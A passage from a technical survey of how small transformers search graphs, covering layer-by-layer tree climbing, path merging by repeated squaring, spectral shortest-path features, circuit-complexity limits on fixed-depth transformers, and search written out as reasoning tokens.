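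The final position then collects these partial paths and merges them where they overlap, so it can move up several edges at once. This network uses merging to supplement the climb, whereas other trained transformers use it as their main algorithm.

A linear probe recovered the expected partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the network uses these paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' states after layer 4 with states from another tree, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five and a large effect beyond that. The effect appears only at distances too long for a single climb, which is good evidence that the network uses the partial paths. The experiment does not show how the network joins them, and Maltoni and Ferrara say the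 exact mechanism is still unexplained.

The last two heads also apply a *one-step look-ahead* heuristic, which favours children of the current node that are not leaves. Linear probes suggest that the network gathers this information late. The F1 score for identifying the current node's children was zero after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The score for identifying which children are leaves was 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6.

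To apply the rule, the two heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each attended edge lowers its child's score and raises its parent's score, and nodes already on the path also lose score. A leaf elsewhere in the tree has no children, so its score only falls. For most other nodes, the gains and losses roughly cancel. The current node's children do not lose score this way, and their scores rise if they have children.

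The rule can avoid only dead ends that are one edge away. It is still useful on long paths because they leave few nodes for side branches. A 13-edge path uses 14 of the 16 nodes, which leaves only two off the path. A network can therefore do well on the longest paths with little search.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing test without scrubbing what the last two heads read from child tokens and register tokens. The network then kept most of its performance at all path lengths. This supports their account of where the extra information comes from. But merging and the look-ahead rule use the same information that was left unscrubbed, so the test cannot confirm how either one works.

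### The eight-edge example

The example graph has 11 nodes, so it needs five more to match the training trees. Suppose the new nodes continue the side branch in a line below Y. The goal is still I, eight edges from A. A single climb would go as follows.

| Layer | Node written at the final position | Edges above I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 0 |
| 2 | H | 1 |
| 3 | G | 2 |
| 4 | F | 3 |
| 5 | E | 4 |
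| 6 | D | 5 |

The climb ends three edges short of A. The network can still get the first two answers, B and then C, right without knowing where I is, because A and B have only one child each.

At C, the model has to choose between D and X, and the goal, I, is six edges away. The look-ahead rule doesn't help because D and X both have a child and both gain. The table suggests that layer 6 would write D just in time, but the last two heads stop following this schedule when the goal is more than five edges away. So we can rely on the climb only as far as F.

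A register token could supply the missing part. Suppose it starts from F in layer 1. By layer 4 it has climbed through E and D to C, while the final position holds I, H, G and F. The two partial paths overlap at F, and together they show that the path from C to I goes through D. A register token that started from X would climb to C, B and A, which would not show how to reach I. The register token that starts from F must also come after the edge from C to D in the prompt.

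Once the network has written D, the goal is five edges away and a single climb is enough. So the only real choice on this route comes one edge too early for the best-supported mechanism to handle.

### What the alignment covers

The schedule describes the final position when the goal is at most five edges away. Brinkmann and colleagues established it for only one ordering of the edges in the prompt. They trained and scored the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, so the 99.7% accuracy covers a wider range of prompts than the schedule does. Their preliminary observations of other orders suggest similar mechanisms with minor variations, such as different register tokens.

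The order of the edges matters because a child token can only use information from earlier in the prompt. When the list runs from the leaves upwards, the edge above a child comes later, so the child's position cannot trace the path up the tree by itself. In the early version of the network, Sheshadri and colleagues saw child tokens collect information from edges further up the tree when the order allowed it. The final position could then pick up several edges from one token. The first deduction heads in their example moved one edge at a time, but the head in the fourth layer attended to two separate edges, and they thought it might be going back two to four edges at once.

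Trees are also an unusually easy case, since only one route leads up from the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues trained another six-layer transformer on graphs with several possible routes between nodes, and some heads in its first three layers showed a similar backward pattern. The only evidence for that network is its attention patterns. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer trained on shortest paths that relies on distances between learned embeddings instead of climbing layer by layer. Brinkmann and colleagues regard their findings as specific to their own model, and say it remains unclear whether large language models solve such tasks similarly.

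Within these limits, Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments confirmed the original findings. They started from the released code, which scored single tokens, although the 99.7% figure is meant to count whole paths. They also found that the training trees contained a clue, because when a parent was not on the main path, its child always had a higher number. With the clue removed and only fully correct paths counted, accuracy was still 99.9%. But in another version of the task, where the network only had to answer whether the root connects to the leaf, accuracy was 80–90% with the clue and 50–60% without it.

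Their experiments also show that the depth a network needs depends strongly on the order in which it writes the answer. A two-layer network without perceptrons reached only 54% when it had to write the path from the root down. It reached 99.7% after two passes through the training data when it could write the path from the leaf up, because each node it wrote gave it the starting point for the next step. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* that even a one-layer transformer with two attention heads can learn to produce the path from the root, if it first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it.

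## Several search steps in one layer

The tree-climbing network of Brinkmann and colleagues joined partial paths only when the goal was too far away for a single climb. Other transformers search mainly by joining partial paths, which lets them cover many hops in a few layers.

### Doubling the radius

Write Rₘ(u) for the set of nodes within m hops of u. A route of at most 2m hops has a midpoint that is at most m hops from either end, so

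R₂ₘ(u) = the union of Rₘ(v) over every v in Rₘ(u)

In the example graph, E is four hops from A, and I is four hops from E. A machine that stores both facts can combine them in one operation to find that I is within eight hops of A. Breadth-first search can't do this because it records only what it has reached from A and keeps no separate record of what can be reached from E.

Repeated squaring of a matrix carries out this update for all nodes at once. Let M have a row and a column for every node. An entry is 1 if the row's node has an edge to the column's node, or if the two are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Then

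M²(u, v) = Σ_w M(u, w) M(w, v)

is positive exactly when v is within two hops of u. Squaring the result gives M⁴, and squaring again gives M⁸.

| Squarings | Radius | Nodes marked in row A | Nodes marked in row E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A, B | E, F |
| 1 | 2 | A, B, C | E, F, G |
| 2 | 4 | A to E, X, Y | E to I |
| 3 | 8 | All 11 | E to I |

Three squarings extend the search radius from one hop to eight, replacing the last seven rounds of an eight-round breadth-first search. Reaching a node d hops away takes log₂ d squarings, rounded up. Overshooting is harmless because the goal stays in the set. For example, if the goal is five hops away, the third squaring extends the radius to eight, which still includes the goal.

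The *min-plus product* does the same for shortest paths. Replace M with a table D of distances, where D(u, v) is the length of the edge from u to v, zero if u and v are the same node, and infinite if there is no edge. Then replace multiplication with addition, and addition with taking the minimum:

(D ⊗ D)(u, v) = min_w [ D(u, w) + D(w, v) ]

Repeated squaring now gives the shortest distances over routes of at most two edges, then four, then eight. In the third squaring, E is the only midpoint that gives a finite distance from A to I, because no other node within four hops of A has I within four hops. The minimum is therefore 4 + 4 = 8. According to course slides from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, a program can skip the tables for other numbers of edges, just as squaring 7 six times gives its 64th power without producing most of the powers in between.

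Value iteration could use the same trick if every action had only one possible outcome, but it would have to store the best total reward between every pair of states rather than just one value per state.

### What the network has to hold

Reducing the depth therefore takes more memory. Breadth-first search on the example needs 11 yes-or-no entries, one per node, while M has 121. Only a few rows of M matter for the route to I. The last doubling uses the four-hop sets of A and E. Those come from the two-hop sets of A, C, E and G, which come from the one-hop sets of A through H. But the route isn't known in advance, so the network has to extend every node's set.

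Attention suits this update well because one attention operation can double the radius at every position at once, if each position can attend to all the others. Suppose the residual stream at each node's position holds that node's set. If the query at A's position is A's set, and the key at every other position is the name of the node there, A's position attends to the positions of the nodes in A's set. If the values are those nodes' own sets, attention adds them up, which produces one row of the matrix product.

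The sets s(3), s(5), s(6) and s(7) may never exist in such a network. It gives the same answers as breadth-first search but runs a different algorithm, and we can distinguish the two by replacing a set. Suppose that before the last doubling we replace the set at E's position, which contains E to I, with one that contains only E and F. Under repeated squaring, A's new set will then lack I, because E is the only node in A's current set that leads to I within four hops. Breadth-first search from A keeps no set for E, so nothing should change.

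### Path merging in a trained transformer

Training can produce an algorithm of this kind. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. Each prompt lists the graph's edges, a start node and a goal node, and the network must name the next node on a route to the goal.

They measure a puzzle's difficulty by its *look-ahead*, the number of hops a network must search to identify the right move. The look-ahead is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest competing branch, whichever is shorter. In the example graph, with the start at C and the goal at I, the goal is six hops away, but the look-ahead is only 2 because the branch through X ends after two hops.

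Random graphs make poor training data for the same reason. Most have a look-ahead of 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 nodes a look-ahead above 6 almost never occurs. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a *balanced distribution*, in which every look-ahead is equally common. To make a puzzle with look-ahead L, their program builds a chain of L edges from start to goal and adds competing branches of L or L + 1 edges, so that the network can't rule them out early.

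At this point the puzzle still contains clues, because the start is the only node with no incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. The program removes these clues by adding a chain that leads into the start, plus extra nodes with up to three parents and three children each. It then shuffles the node names.

The main model has six layers with one attention head each. Because the edges come in random order, Saparov and colleagues let every token attend to every other, including later ones. After training on 883 million balanced puzzles with look-aheads of up to 20, the model was almost perfect on unseen puzzles, including random graphs and star-shaped graphs with chains radiating from the start. A model trained on random graphs did badly on longer look-aheads, including some, such as 5, that had occurred in its training. Even with balanced data, fewer training runs succeeded as the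 graphs grew.

Saparov and colleagues propose that the successful model uses *path merging*. Each node's position holds a set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, attention selects a node at the outer edge of this set and adds that node's set to it. The sets may also contain nodes that lead to the current node.

### Reconstructing the computation

To test this proposal, they reconstructed a *computation graph* for each input, a record of which positions passed information to which others in each layer. Starting with the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final position to zero or raised it to the largest value in its row. They marked the weight as important if this change lowered the score of the network's answer by more than a threshold. In earlier layers, they also marked weights that affected the important ones in the last layer.

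They then worked out what information each important weight depended on by replacing a node name in the prompt with an unused one, or erasing a position's label, and checking whether the match between query and key changed. Finally, they went through the layers from first to last and kept an operation only if earlier operations could have supplied the information it depended on and its output contributed to the answer.

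Saparov and colleagues analysed 2,000 unseen inputs, 100 for each look-ahead. They counted an input as explained by path merging if, for every node on the route, an unbroken chain of merges led from that node's token to the final position. Path merging explained almost all of the inputs in the trained models, but they did not find it in a network with random weights using the same analysis.

The untrained control shows that the analysis does not find path merging in every network. But a random network cannot solve the puzzles at all, so a network that solved them by some other method would be a harder test. The analysis also discards operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes connected to the start or goal, so the network could be using heuristics alongside the merges, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. Changing an attention weight shows that a connection matters, but not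 that the network would continue correctly from a set taken from another graph. A swap like the one at E's position would test that.

### Merges without a fixed schedule

Many of the merges were smaller than they could have been. Suppose every set in the example has a radius of 2. Copying the set at C to A's position would increase the radius of A's set to 4, while copying the set at B would increase it only to 3. Saparov and colleagues call a merge maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, and well below 100% of the merges were maximal.

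Training did little to discourage small merges, because the network had more layers than it needed. If one layer joined the two ends of each edge, the other five could reach 32 hops by doubling the distance at each layer, and no training puzzle needed more than 20. Small merges also help to explain why the model generalized so little to longer look-aheads. A model trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, whereas a network that always made the largest merge would have handled much longer ones.

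When merges are irregular, no single schedule holds for all inputs. A schedule must assign one depth, d(4), to the set s(4). Suppose all sets have a radius of 2 after layer 2, and in layer 3 A's position copies from C on one input and from B on another. Then s(4) exists after layer 3 on the first input but not on the second, so a swap at that depth would work only on the first. Even on a single input, the sets at different positions may have different radii after the same layer.

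Allowing a separate schedule for each input would give the alignment so much freedom that a good fit would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher could predict the merges beforehand, for example from the order of the edges in the prompt. The local rule can still hold on every input, with each merge forming the union of sets the network has already computed.

The density of the graph may also affect where merging happens. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, studied five-layer transformers trained to find paths. They used circuit tracing, which trains more readable substitutes for parts of a network to follow information through it. The relevant edges often merged in layer 1 or 2 on graphs with a density of 0.4, while layer 3 played a larger part at a density of 0.6. Their measure is the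 share of traced tokens that bear on the answer, so it locates merging only roughly and gives no radius.

Doubling takes less memory when each position leads to only one other, because each position then needs only a pointer instead of a set. If every position has a pointer that leads m hops away, each can double that distance by copying the pointer at its destination. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) trained transformers on a task of this kind, repeating the operation of an induction head k times. Each extra layer exponentially increased what the networks could learn, and the attention patterns of sufficiently deep networks matched this doubling method.

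Climbing up a tree also needs only one pointer per node, but the network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied moved one edge per layer. The difference may come from the leaf-to-root order of their prompts, which kept each child's position from extending its pointer up the tree.

### A construction that doubles in every layer

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) designed a transformer that doubles on a regular schedule. It performs depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backtracks, and it writes each move as a token. Before each move, it checks whether any unvisited child of the current node is close enough to the goal. If none is, it takes the first unvisited child in a fixed order, or backtracks if there are none left.

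The *look-ahead horizon* of a network is the largest number of hops it can search before it gives an answer. For this design with k layers, where k is at least 3, the horizon is 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³. The layers work as follows:

- Layer 1 brings the two ends of each edge together at one position and copies the goal to every position.
- Layer 2 gives each edge two sets, one with the nodes within one hop of its source and the other with those within one hop of its destination. It also scores the ordinary depth-first moves.
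- Layers 3 to k − 1 each double the radius of all these sets.
- Layer k finds the unvisited children of the current node that have the goal in their set.

After k − 3 doublings the sets have a radius of 2ᵏ⁻³, and moving to the child adds one hop. The last column of the table gives the horizon for the tree-climbing network's schedule, which is one preparatory layer followed by one hop per layer.

| Layers (k) | Doublings | Horizon with doubling | Horizon at one hop per layer |
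|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 33 | 7 |
| 12 | 9 | 513 | 11 |

Doubling has no advantage until the fifth layer. At C in the example graph, the goal I is six hops away, and a five-layer network still can't find it. If X came before D in the fixed order, the network would visit X and Y and return to C, wasting four moves. A six-layer network would go straight to D.

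Ma and Sojoudi also work out how much memory their network needs. It keeps sets for every edge, not just every node, and each entry is a count that the network never reduces to yes or no. A doubling can roughly square these counts, so the number of bits the proof allows per entry doubles with every extra layer. Precision therefore has to grow about as fast as the horizon.

A longer horizon does not guarantee the shortest route, because the last layer tests only whether the goal is within the radius. For example, if u has edges to both v and the goal, and v also has an edge to the goal, the network may go from u to the goal through v. Training is also not guaranteed to find the doubling layers. Ma and Sojoudi proved their results in Lean, a proof-checking language, but their theorem about training covers only a two-layer network that does ordinary depth-first search and whose first layer they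 fixed in advance.

### When training finds the algorithm

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, give a construction and a theory of training. Their network has to decide whether each pair of nodes in an undirected graph is connected. Its input already contains the rows of M, so it needs no layer to join the ends of edges.

They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the task on every graph with a diameter (the greatest distance between any two connected nodes) of up to 3ᴸ. They also proved that such a network must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3ᴸ + 1 if its weights are non-negative.

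The radius triples because attention can compare one set with another. If the sets of two nodes overlap and each has a radius of m, the nodes are within 2m hops of each other, so copying the other node's set extends the radius to as much as 3m. The undirected version of the example has a diameter of 8, so two layers are enough. With the weights used in the proof, the first layer produces sets of radius 2 and 3, and the second produces sets of radius 6 to 9, so no set ever has a radius of 4 or 5.

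Trained networks showed the predicted limits. On random graphs, two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 hops apart, and three-layer networks for nodes up to 27 hops apart, but neither was reliable beyond its limit. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit as the simplified one.

Whether a network learns the algorithm depends on its training graphs. Ye and colleagues separated the weights into a part that computes powers of M and a part that uses each node's degree, the number of edges it has. The second part is effectively a heuristic that two nodes with many edges are probably connected. If many connected pairs are too far apart for a network of that depth to link using powers of M, training strengthens the heuristic. If nearly all connected pairs are within range, the heuristic mainly causes errors on graphs with separate parts, so training suppresses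 it.

A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new random graphs. It failed on almost every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though the longest distance within a chain was only nine hops. After Ye and colleagues removed all training graphs with a diameter above nine, the network could handle the chains.

Training on graphs that are too easy causes a different problem. A one-layer network can cover three hops, but one trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2 did not generalize to longer chains. We therefore can't infer how many search steps each layer performs from the number of layers alone. Two networks of the same depth may do equally well on random graphs even if only one computes reachable sets.

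### Shortest paths without search steps

A network can also find long routes without computing reachable sets or relying on a crude heuristic. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. The transformers reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs. The longest possible route has nine hops, which two tripling layers could cover, but the researchers found no evidence of dynamic programming, which builds long routes from shorter ones.

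The first layer instead gives each edge a vector, with similar vectors for edges that are close together. These vectors resemble coordinates from spectral graph theory, which describes graphs by the eigenvectors of matrices. To calculate the coordinates, we form the *line graph*, which has a node for every edge of the original graph and links two of these nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Its normalized Laplacian is the matrix with entries

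L(e, f) = 1 if e = f; −1/√(deg(e) deg(f)) if e and f are linked; 0 otherwise

where deg(e) is the number of links that e has. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change slowly from one linked node to the next, so their entries work as coordinates that place neighbouring edges near each other. In a model with four attention heads, distances between the learned edge vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in these coordinates.

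In the second layer, one head attends to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the goal. Cohen and colleagues inferred that the network finds the closest pair of edges between the two groups and moves along the one at the current node. In the undirected example, the edge from C to D is closer to the edge from H to I than the edge from C to X is, so the next node after C is D. They programmed this rule using the eigenvectors and no neural network, and it was 99.32% accurate.

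*Spectral Journey* also predicted that the network would need at least as many dimensions as a graph has edges. A ten-node graph can have 45 edges. Models with 64 dimensions or more learned the task, while one with 32 failed until the graphs were limited to at most 25 edges. The rest of the evidence is mostly correlational. Two methods with almost the same accuracy may choose differently on particular graphs, and the paper does not explain how a single layer computes vectors that resemble eigenvectors.

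*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes networks that memorize a graph and arrange it in a similar global geometry without any training on path-finding. The paper traces this to a spectral bias in learning in a simplified two-layer model, but the cause in full-sized sequence models is still unknown.

If the spectral account of the shortest-path networks is right, they have no search steps to match to layers. No layer would hold the set of nodes within three hops of A and then add those four hops away. But the edge vectors encode approximate distances, so a probe trained to detect whether E is within four hops of A might succeed after the first layer, and a researcher could mistake this for four rounds of search.

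## What a fixed number of layers rules out

Every network described so far searched graphs of limited size. Counting search steps does not prove researchers' common claim that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot run an unbounded search, because doubling covers many hops in a few layers and a cleverer algorithm might cover more. A proof has to rule out all shortcuts, including undiscovered ones.

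If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no single transformer with fixed layers and weights can correctly decide, in one run, whether a directed route leads from the start to the goal in every graph of every size.

### Circuits of fixed depth

The argument compares transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of gates wired together without loops, and its depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. A *threshold gate* checks whether at least, or at most, some number of its inputs are 1. Given 110011, a gate testing for "at most three" outputs 0, because four of the bits are 1.

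| Class | Problems that can be solved with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | Threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size | Are most of these bits 1? |
| NC¹ | Two-input gates, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length | Is this logical formula true? |
| L | Enough memory to point to a fixed number of places in the input | Does a route join two nodes in an undirected graph? |
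| NL | The same memory, plus the ability to guess | Does a directed route lead from A to I? |
| P | Polynomial time | What follows from a set of if-then rules? |

Each class contains the ones above it. Directed search is in NL because a machine can guess the route one node at a time. From node C, it guesses the next node D, checks that the edge from C to D exists, and then discards C, so it doesn't need to store the set of reached nodes.

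*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a fixed-depth transformer can compute only functions in TC⁰ in one run. The proof assumes that the number of bits in each value grows with the logarithm of the prompt length, which is enough to index any position but not to store the whole prompt in one vector. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do arithmetic on numbers this short, including attention's sums over all positions, so a fixed number of layers can be converted into a circuit of fixed depth, however long the prompt.

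Graph connectivity is *complete* for L when the graph is undirected and for NL when it is directed, which means that a simple procedure can translate any other problem in the class into it. A fixed-depth transformer that solved directed connectivity on all graphs would therefore put all of NL in TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe that NL is larger than TC⁰, but this is the unproved part of the argument.

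Extra width does not remove the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC⁰ even if the size of its vectors, or the number of blank *padding tokens* added to its prompt, grows polynomially with the input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with enough padding can solve every problem in TC⁰, so the bound is exact. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends this result to other kinds of attention and other widths, but finds that the class shrinks to AC⁰ if the number of bits per value stays constant, as it does in practice. AC⁰ excludes even the problem of deciding whether most of the input bits are 1.

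### Depth that grows with the logarithm

A small amount of extra depth changes the result. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a looped transformer that solves connectivity on any graph of n nodes in log₂ n passes, rounded up. It starts with B₀(i, j), which is true if i and j are the same node or an edge leads from i to j, and repeats two rules:

C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) = B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j)

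B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) = C_{ℓ+1}(i, k, j) for at least one k

B_ℓ(i, j) is true if j is within 2^ℓ hops of i, so each pass doubles the radius. The prompt has one token for each of the n² pairs of nodes and one padding token for each of the n³ triples. In the first layer of a pass, the token for (i, k, j) attends to the tokens for (i, k) and (k, j) and checks whether B_ℓ is true for both pairs. In the second layer, the token for (i, j) attends to the tokens for all triples (i, k, j) and checks whether any k passed the first check. Before the loop, 17 layers prepare the input, mostly by working out which pair or triple each token stands for. One layer after the loop reads the answer.

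The 11-node example needs four passes, which gives an effective depth of 26. After layer 17 + 2ℓ, the state contains the nodes within 2^ℓ hops of A. A network that moved one hop per layer would finish this graph in fewer layers. The construction saves layers only on graphs of about 30 nodes or more.

Logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates probably cannot solve this problem, because NC¹ would then equal NL. The transformer can solve it because attention reads every position at once, so one layer can check all n midpoints.

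*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* reaches a similar result by a different method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky compare transformers with a network of machines that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer can simulate R rounds with R + 1 layers. Using a known algorithm for such machines, they show that depth proportional to log D is enough to find the connected components of an undirected graph, where D is the largest diameter of any component. The depth depends on this diameter rather than the number of nodes. Their transformer also reads an ordinary edge list, without a padding token for every triple of nodes.

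The machines can also simulate transformers, which gives evidence that transformers of moderate width cannot do much better. According to a standard conjecture, the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Every node in either graph has exactly two neighbours, so no local check can tell the graphs apart.

### Exact search up to a fixed size

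All of these limits concern inputs that grow without bound. For a network with d layers, the connectivity construction works whenever

18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that 32 layers are enough for every graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion nodes. The amount of padding would become a limit much earlier than the number of layers. A 128-node graph needs about two million padding tokens, and a graph of 2.1 billion nodes would need about 10²⁸. The construction also assumes that attention goes only to the best-matching positions. Ordinary attention can approximate this up to a given length, but not for all lengths.

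The membership of transformers in TC⁰ therefore counts only against the claim that a network runs exact breadth-first search on graphs of every size. It does not count against the same claim about graphs of 50 nodes, and it cannot explain why a 32-layer model fails on a graph of that size.

### Searches that probably do not compress

Doubling works for reachability because a table with one entry per pair of nodes is enough, however many hops it covers. No similarly small table is known for searches over rules with several conditions, such as "if p and q, then r". A program that applies such rules adds facts in rounds until nothing changes, as breadth-first search does. But r depends on p and q together, so a table of pairs cannot record that dependence. A table with an entry for every set of facts would be far too large, since even 20 facts form more than a million sets.

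This problem is *P-complete*. Researchers conjecture that P is larger than NC, the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with depth bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that looped transformers with padding can solve exactly the problems in NC when their number of passes has the same kind of bound. If the conjecture is true, rule-based search needs more depth than any such bound allows.

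Planning problems also differ in how well they can be solved in parallel. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal policy is P-complete, whether the horizon is finite, infinite with discounting, or infinite with average costs. If every action has only one possible outcome, all three versions can be solved very fast in parallel.

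In the deterministic case, value iteration can use doubling, as described earlier. With chance outcomes, a plan must specify what to do after each possible result. If every state has two actions and each action has two possible outcomes, there are 2 plans of one move, 8 of two moves, 128 of three and 32,768 of four. Ordinary value iteration avoids this growth by keeping only the best action at each state, but it cannot choose that action until it has the values of the states that follow. The stronger evidence against a shortcut is that the problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. The growth in plans does not by itself rule out a shortcut.

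The 5,000 layers that Wang and colleagues used for mazes therefore don't show how much depth a maze requires. Their convolution takes input only from neighbouring cells. If each move has only one possible outcome, 11 doublings of the path length are enough to cover a route of 1,800 steps, although the table of all pairs of cells in a 100 × 100 maze would have 100 million entries.

Approximate planning is easier. *Solving h horizon stationary Markov decision problems* gives a method that finds a nearly optimal solution in time proportional to the logarithm of the horizon. With discounting, a long horizon need not require many backups. If γ is 0.9, the remaining error in the values falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 backups, however far ahead the planner looks. That accuracy may still be too low for finding a route, because a reward of 1 that is 100 moves away adds less than 0.0001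 to the value at the start.

Pérez, Shirmohammadi and colleagues proved that exactly computing an optimal policy for a given finite horizon is EXPTIME-complete if the horizon is written in binary. A horizon of a million takes only 20 bits to write, so the number of backups can be exponential in the length of the input. EXPTIME-complete problems are known to lie outside P, so it follows without any unproven conjecture that no fixed-depth transformer can solve all cases of this one.

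### What training finds

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a simpler repeated update, computing the running product of a sequence of permutations of five objects. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest prefix that each could handle with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best of several runs. Doubling this length took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the four that their theory requires when each layer has its own weights. Doubling the width of a six-layer network lengthened the prefix by only about seven positions.

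Training was much less successful on graph search. Saparov and colleagues, who found path merging in their successful models, also trained eight-layer networks on increasingly large graphs, with 14 random starts for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of runs that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. Lack of depth is unlikely to be the cause, because one layer could join the ends of each edge and the other seven could reach 128 hops by doubling the distance at each layer.

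They then kept the graphs at 31 nodes and made the networks larger. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it and solve the task. A decoder-only design closer to current language models behaved similarly. Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not produce robust search, but allow that much larger models, looped transformers or a training curriculum might. Their evidence comes from small networks that learned a single task from scratch with few random starts, so it is a poor basis for predictions about large language models.

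Later work attributes the failures partly to the training data. Removing graphs beyond the network's range from that data fixed the failure on separate chains that Ye and colleagues had seen, but adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not. Leaving in a small share of those graphs did no harm. The three-layer networks in this later work were also reliable within their range on 64-node graphs, but they only had to judge connectivity in undirected graphs, which is an easier task. Out-of-range training graphs also don't explain the failures that Saparov and colleagues saw, because an eight-layer network could in principle have solved all of the 31-node puzzles.

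### When each search step is a token

A language model that writes out its reasoning is not subject to the single-run limit, because each written token carries the result of the last layer back to the first layer of the next run. The number of written tokens still has to grow fast enough with the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens stays in TC⁰. The same number of passes through a loop is enough for connectivity, because each pass updates every position, while a written step adds only one token.

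Depth-first search suits this format because the text can record where the search has been. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough to choose each move, and that a single layer would have to be much larger. They define a layer's size as the number of heads times the width times the bits per value, which is the amount of information the layer can deliver to one position. For a graph of N nodes with many edges, one layer needs a size proportional to N² even to find the only edge that leaves a given node. The two ends of an edge are separate tokens, and when the single layer reads the far end, that position has no information about the near end yet. The final position can't look up the right edge, so it has to take in a summary of the whole edge list. With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough. The result does not cover the number of weights or the running time.

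In their two-layer network, the first layer joins the ends of each edge and records each move in the written trace. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head raises the score of every child of the current node and cancels the score of any node already visited.
- The backtracking head looks at the moves into and out of the current node. Trips to a child and back cancel out, which leaves a smaller score for the node from which the search first arrived.

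The search therefore moves to an unvisited child whenever there is one and otherwise backtracks. If X comes before D in the example graph, the trace is A, B, C, X, Y, X, C, D, E, F, G, H, I. The search takes 12 moves to cover a route of eight hops, but the network needs no more layers for a longer graph.

Ma and Sojoudi trained only the second layer, on relabelled copies of a single 16-node graph. They tested it on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs, and it eventually chose a valid move in all of them.

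Saparov and colleagues had less success when they trained whole networks to write out searches. Writing out the search meant that three layers were enough to learn the next depth-first move at every graph size they tried, but learning became harder as the graphs grew. On 35-node graphs, larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total. They also tried *selection-inference*, in which the network first picks a visited node with an unvisited child, then names such a child. Four-layer networks again struggled on larger graphs, and increasing the network's size did not help at 45 nodes.

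He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, proved that if a trained model's written reasoning is replaced with text that does not depend on it, such as filler tokens, the model can be no more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit. Four-layer transformers that wrote out running products of permutations were correct for every tested length from 8 to 128. Their accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60, when the team erased the reasoning. Open reasoning models lost 52 to 82 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks when their reasoning was erased. The mathematics results are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on those problems.

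When each search step is a token, the schedule in an alignment claim instead gives the token after which the text determines s(k), and the layers only have to carry out one step. Researchers can read the trace and test it by editing the text. Suppose again that X comes before D and the trace so far is A, B, C. A network that relies on the trace should write X next. If we add X, Y, X, C to the trace, it should write D. A network that searches ahead as far as node I within a single run would write D both times.

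The edit has to come before the search is finished. He and colleagues found that shuffling the sentences of a completed chain did no harm, because the model could still find the answer in them. Editing a completed chain therefore tests how the model reads its answer and reveals little about how it searched. Editing the text also changes every internal state computed from it, so locating the layers that reconstruct the visited set still requires swapping internal states within a run. The text also need not mean what it appears to mean, since the proofs in *Ceiling of a Task* hold even if people can't read the reasoning.

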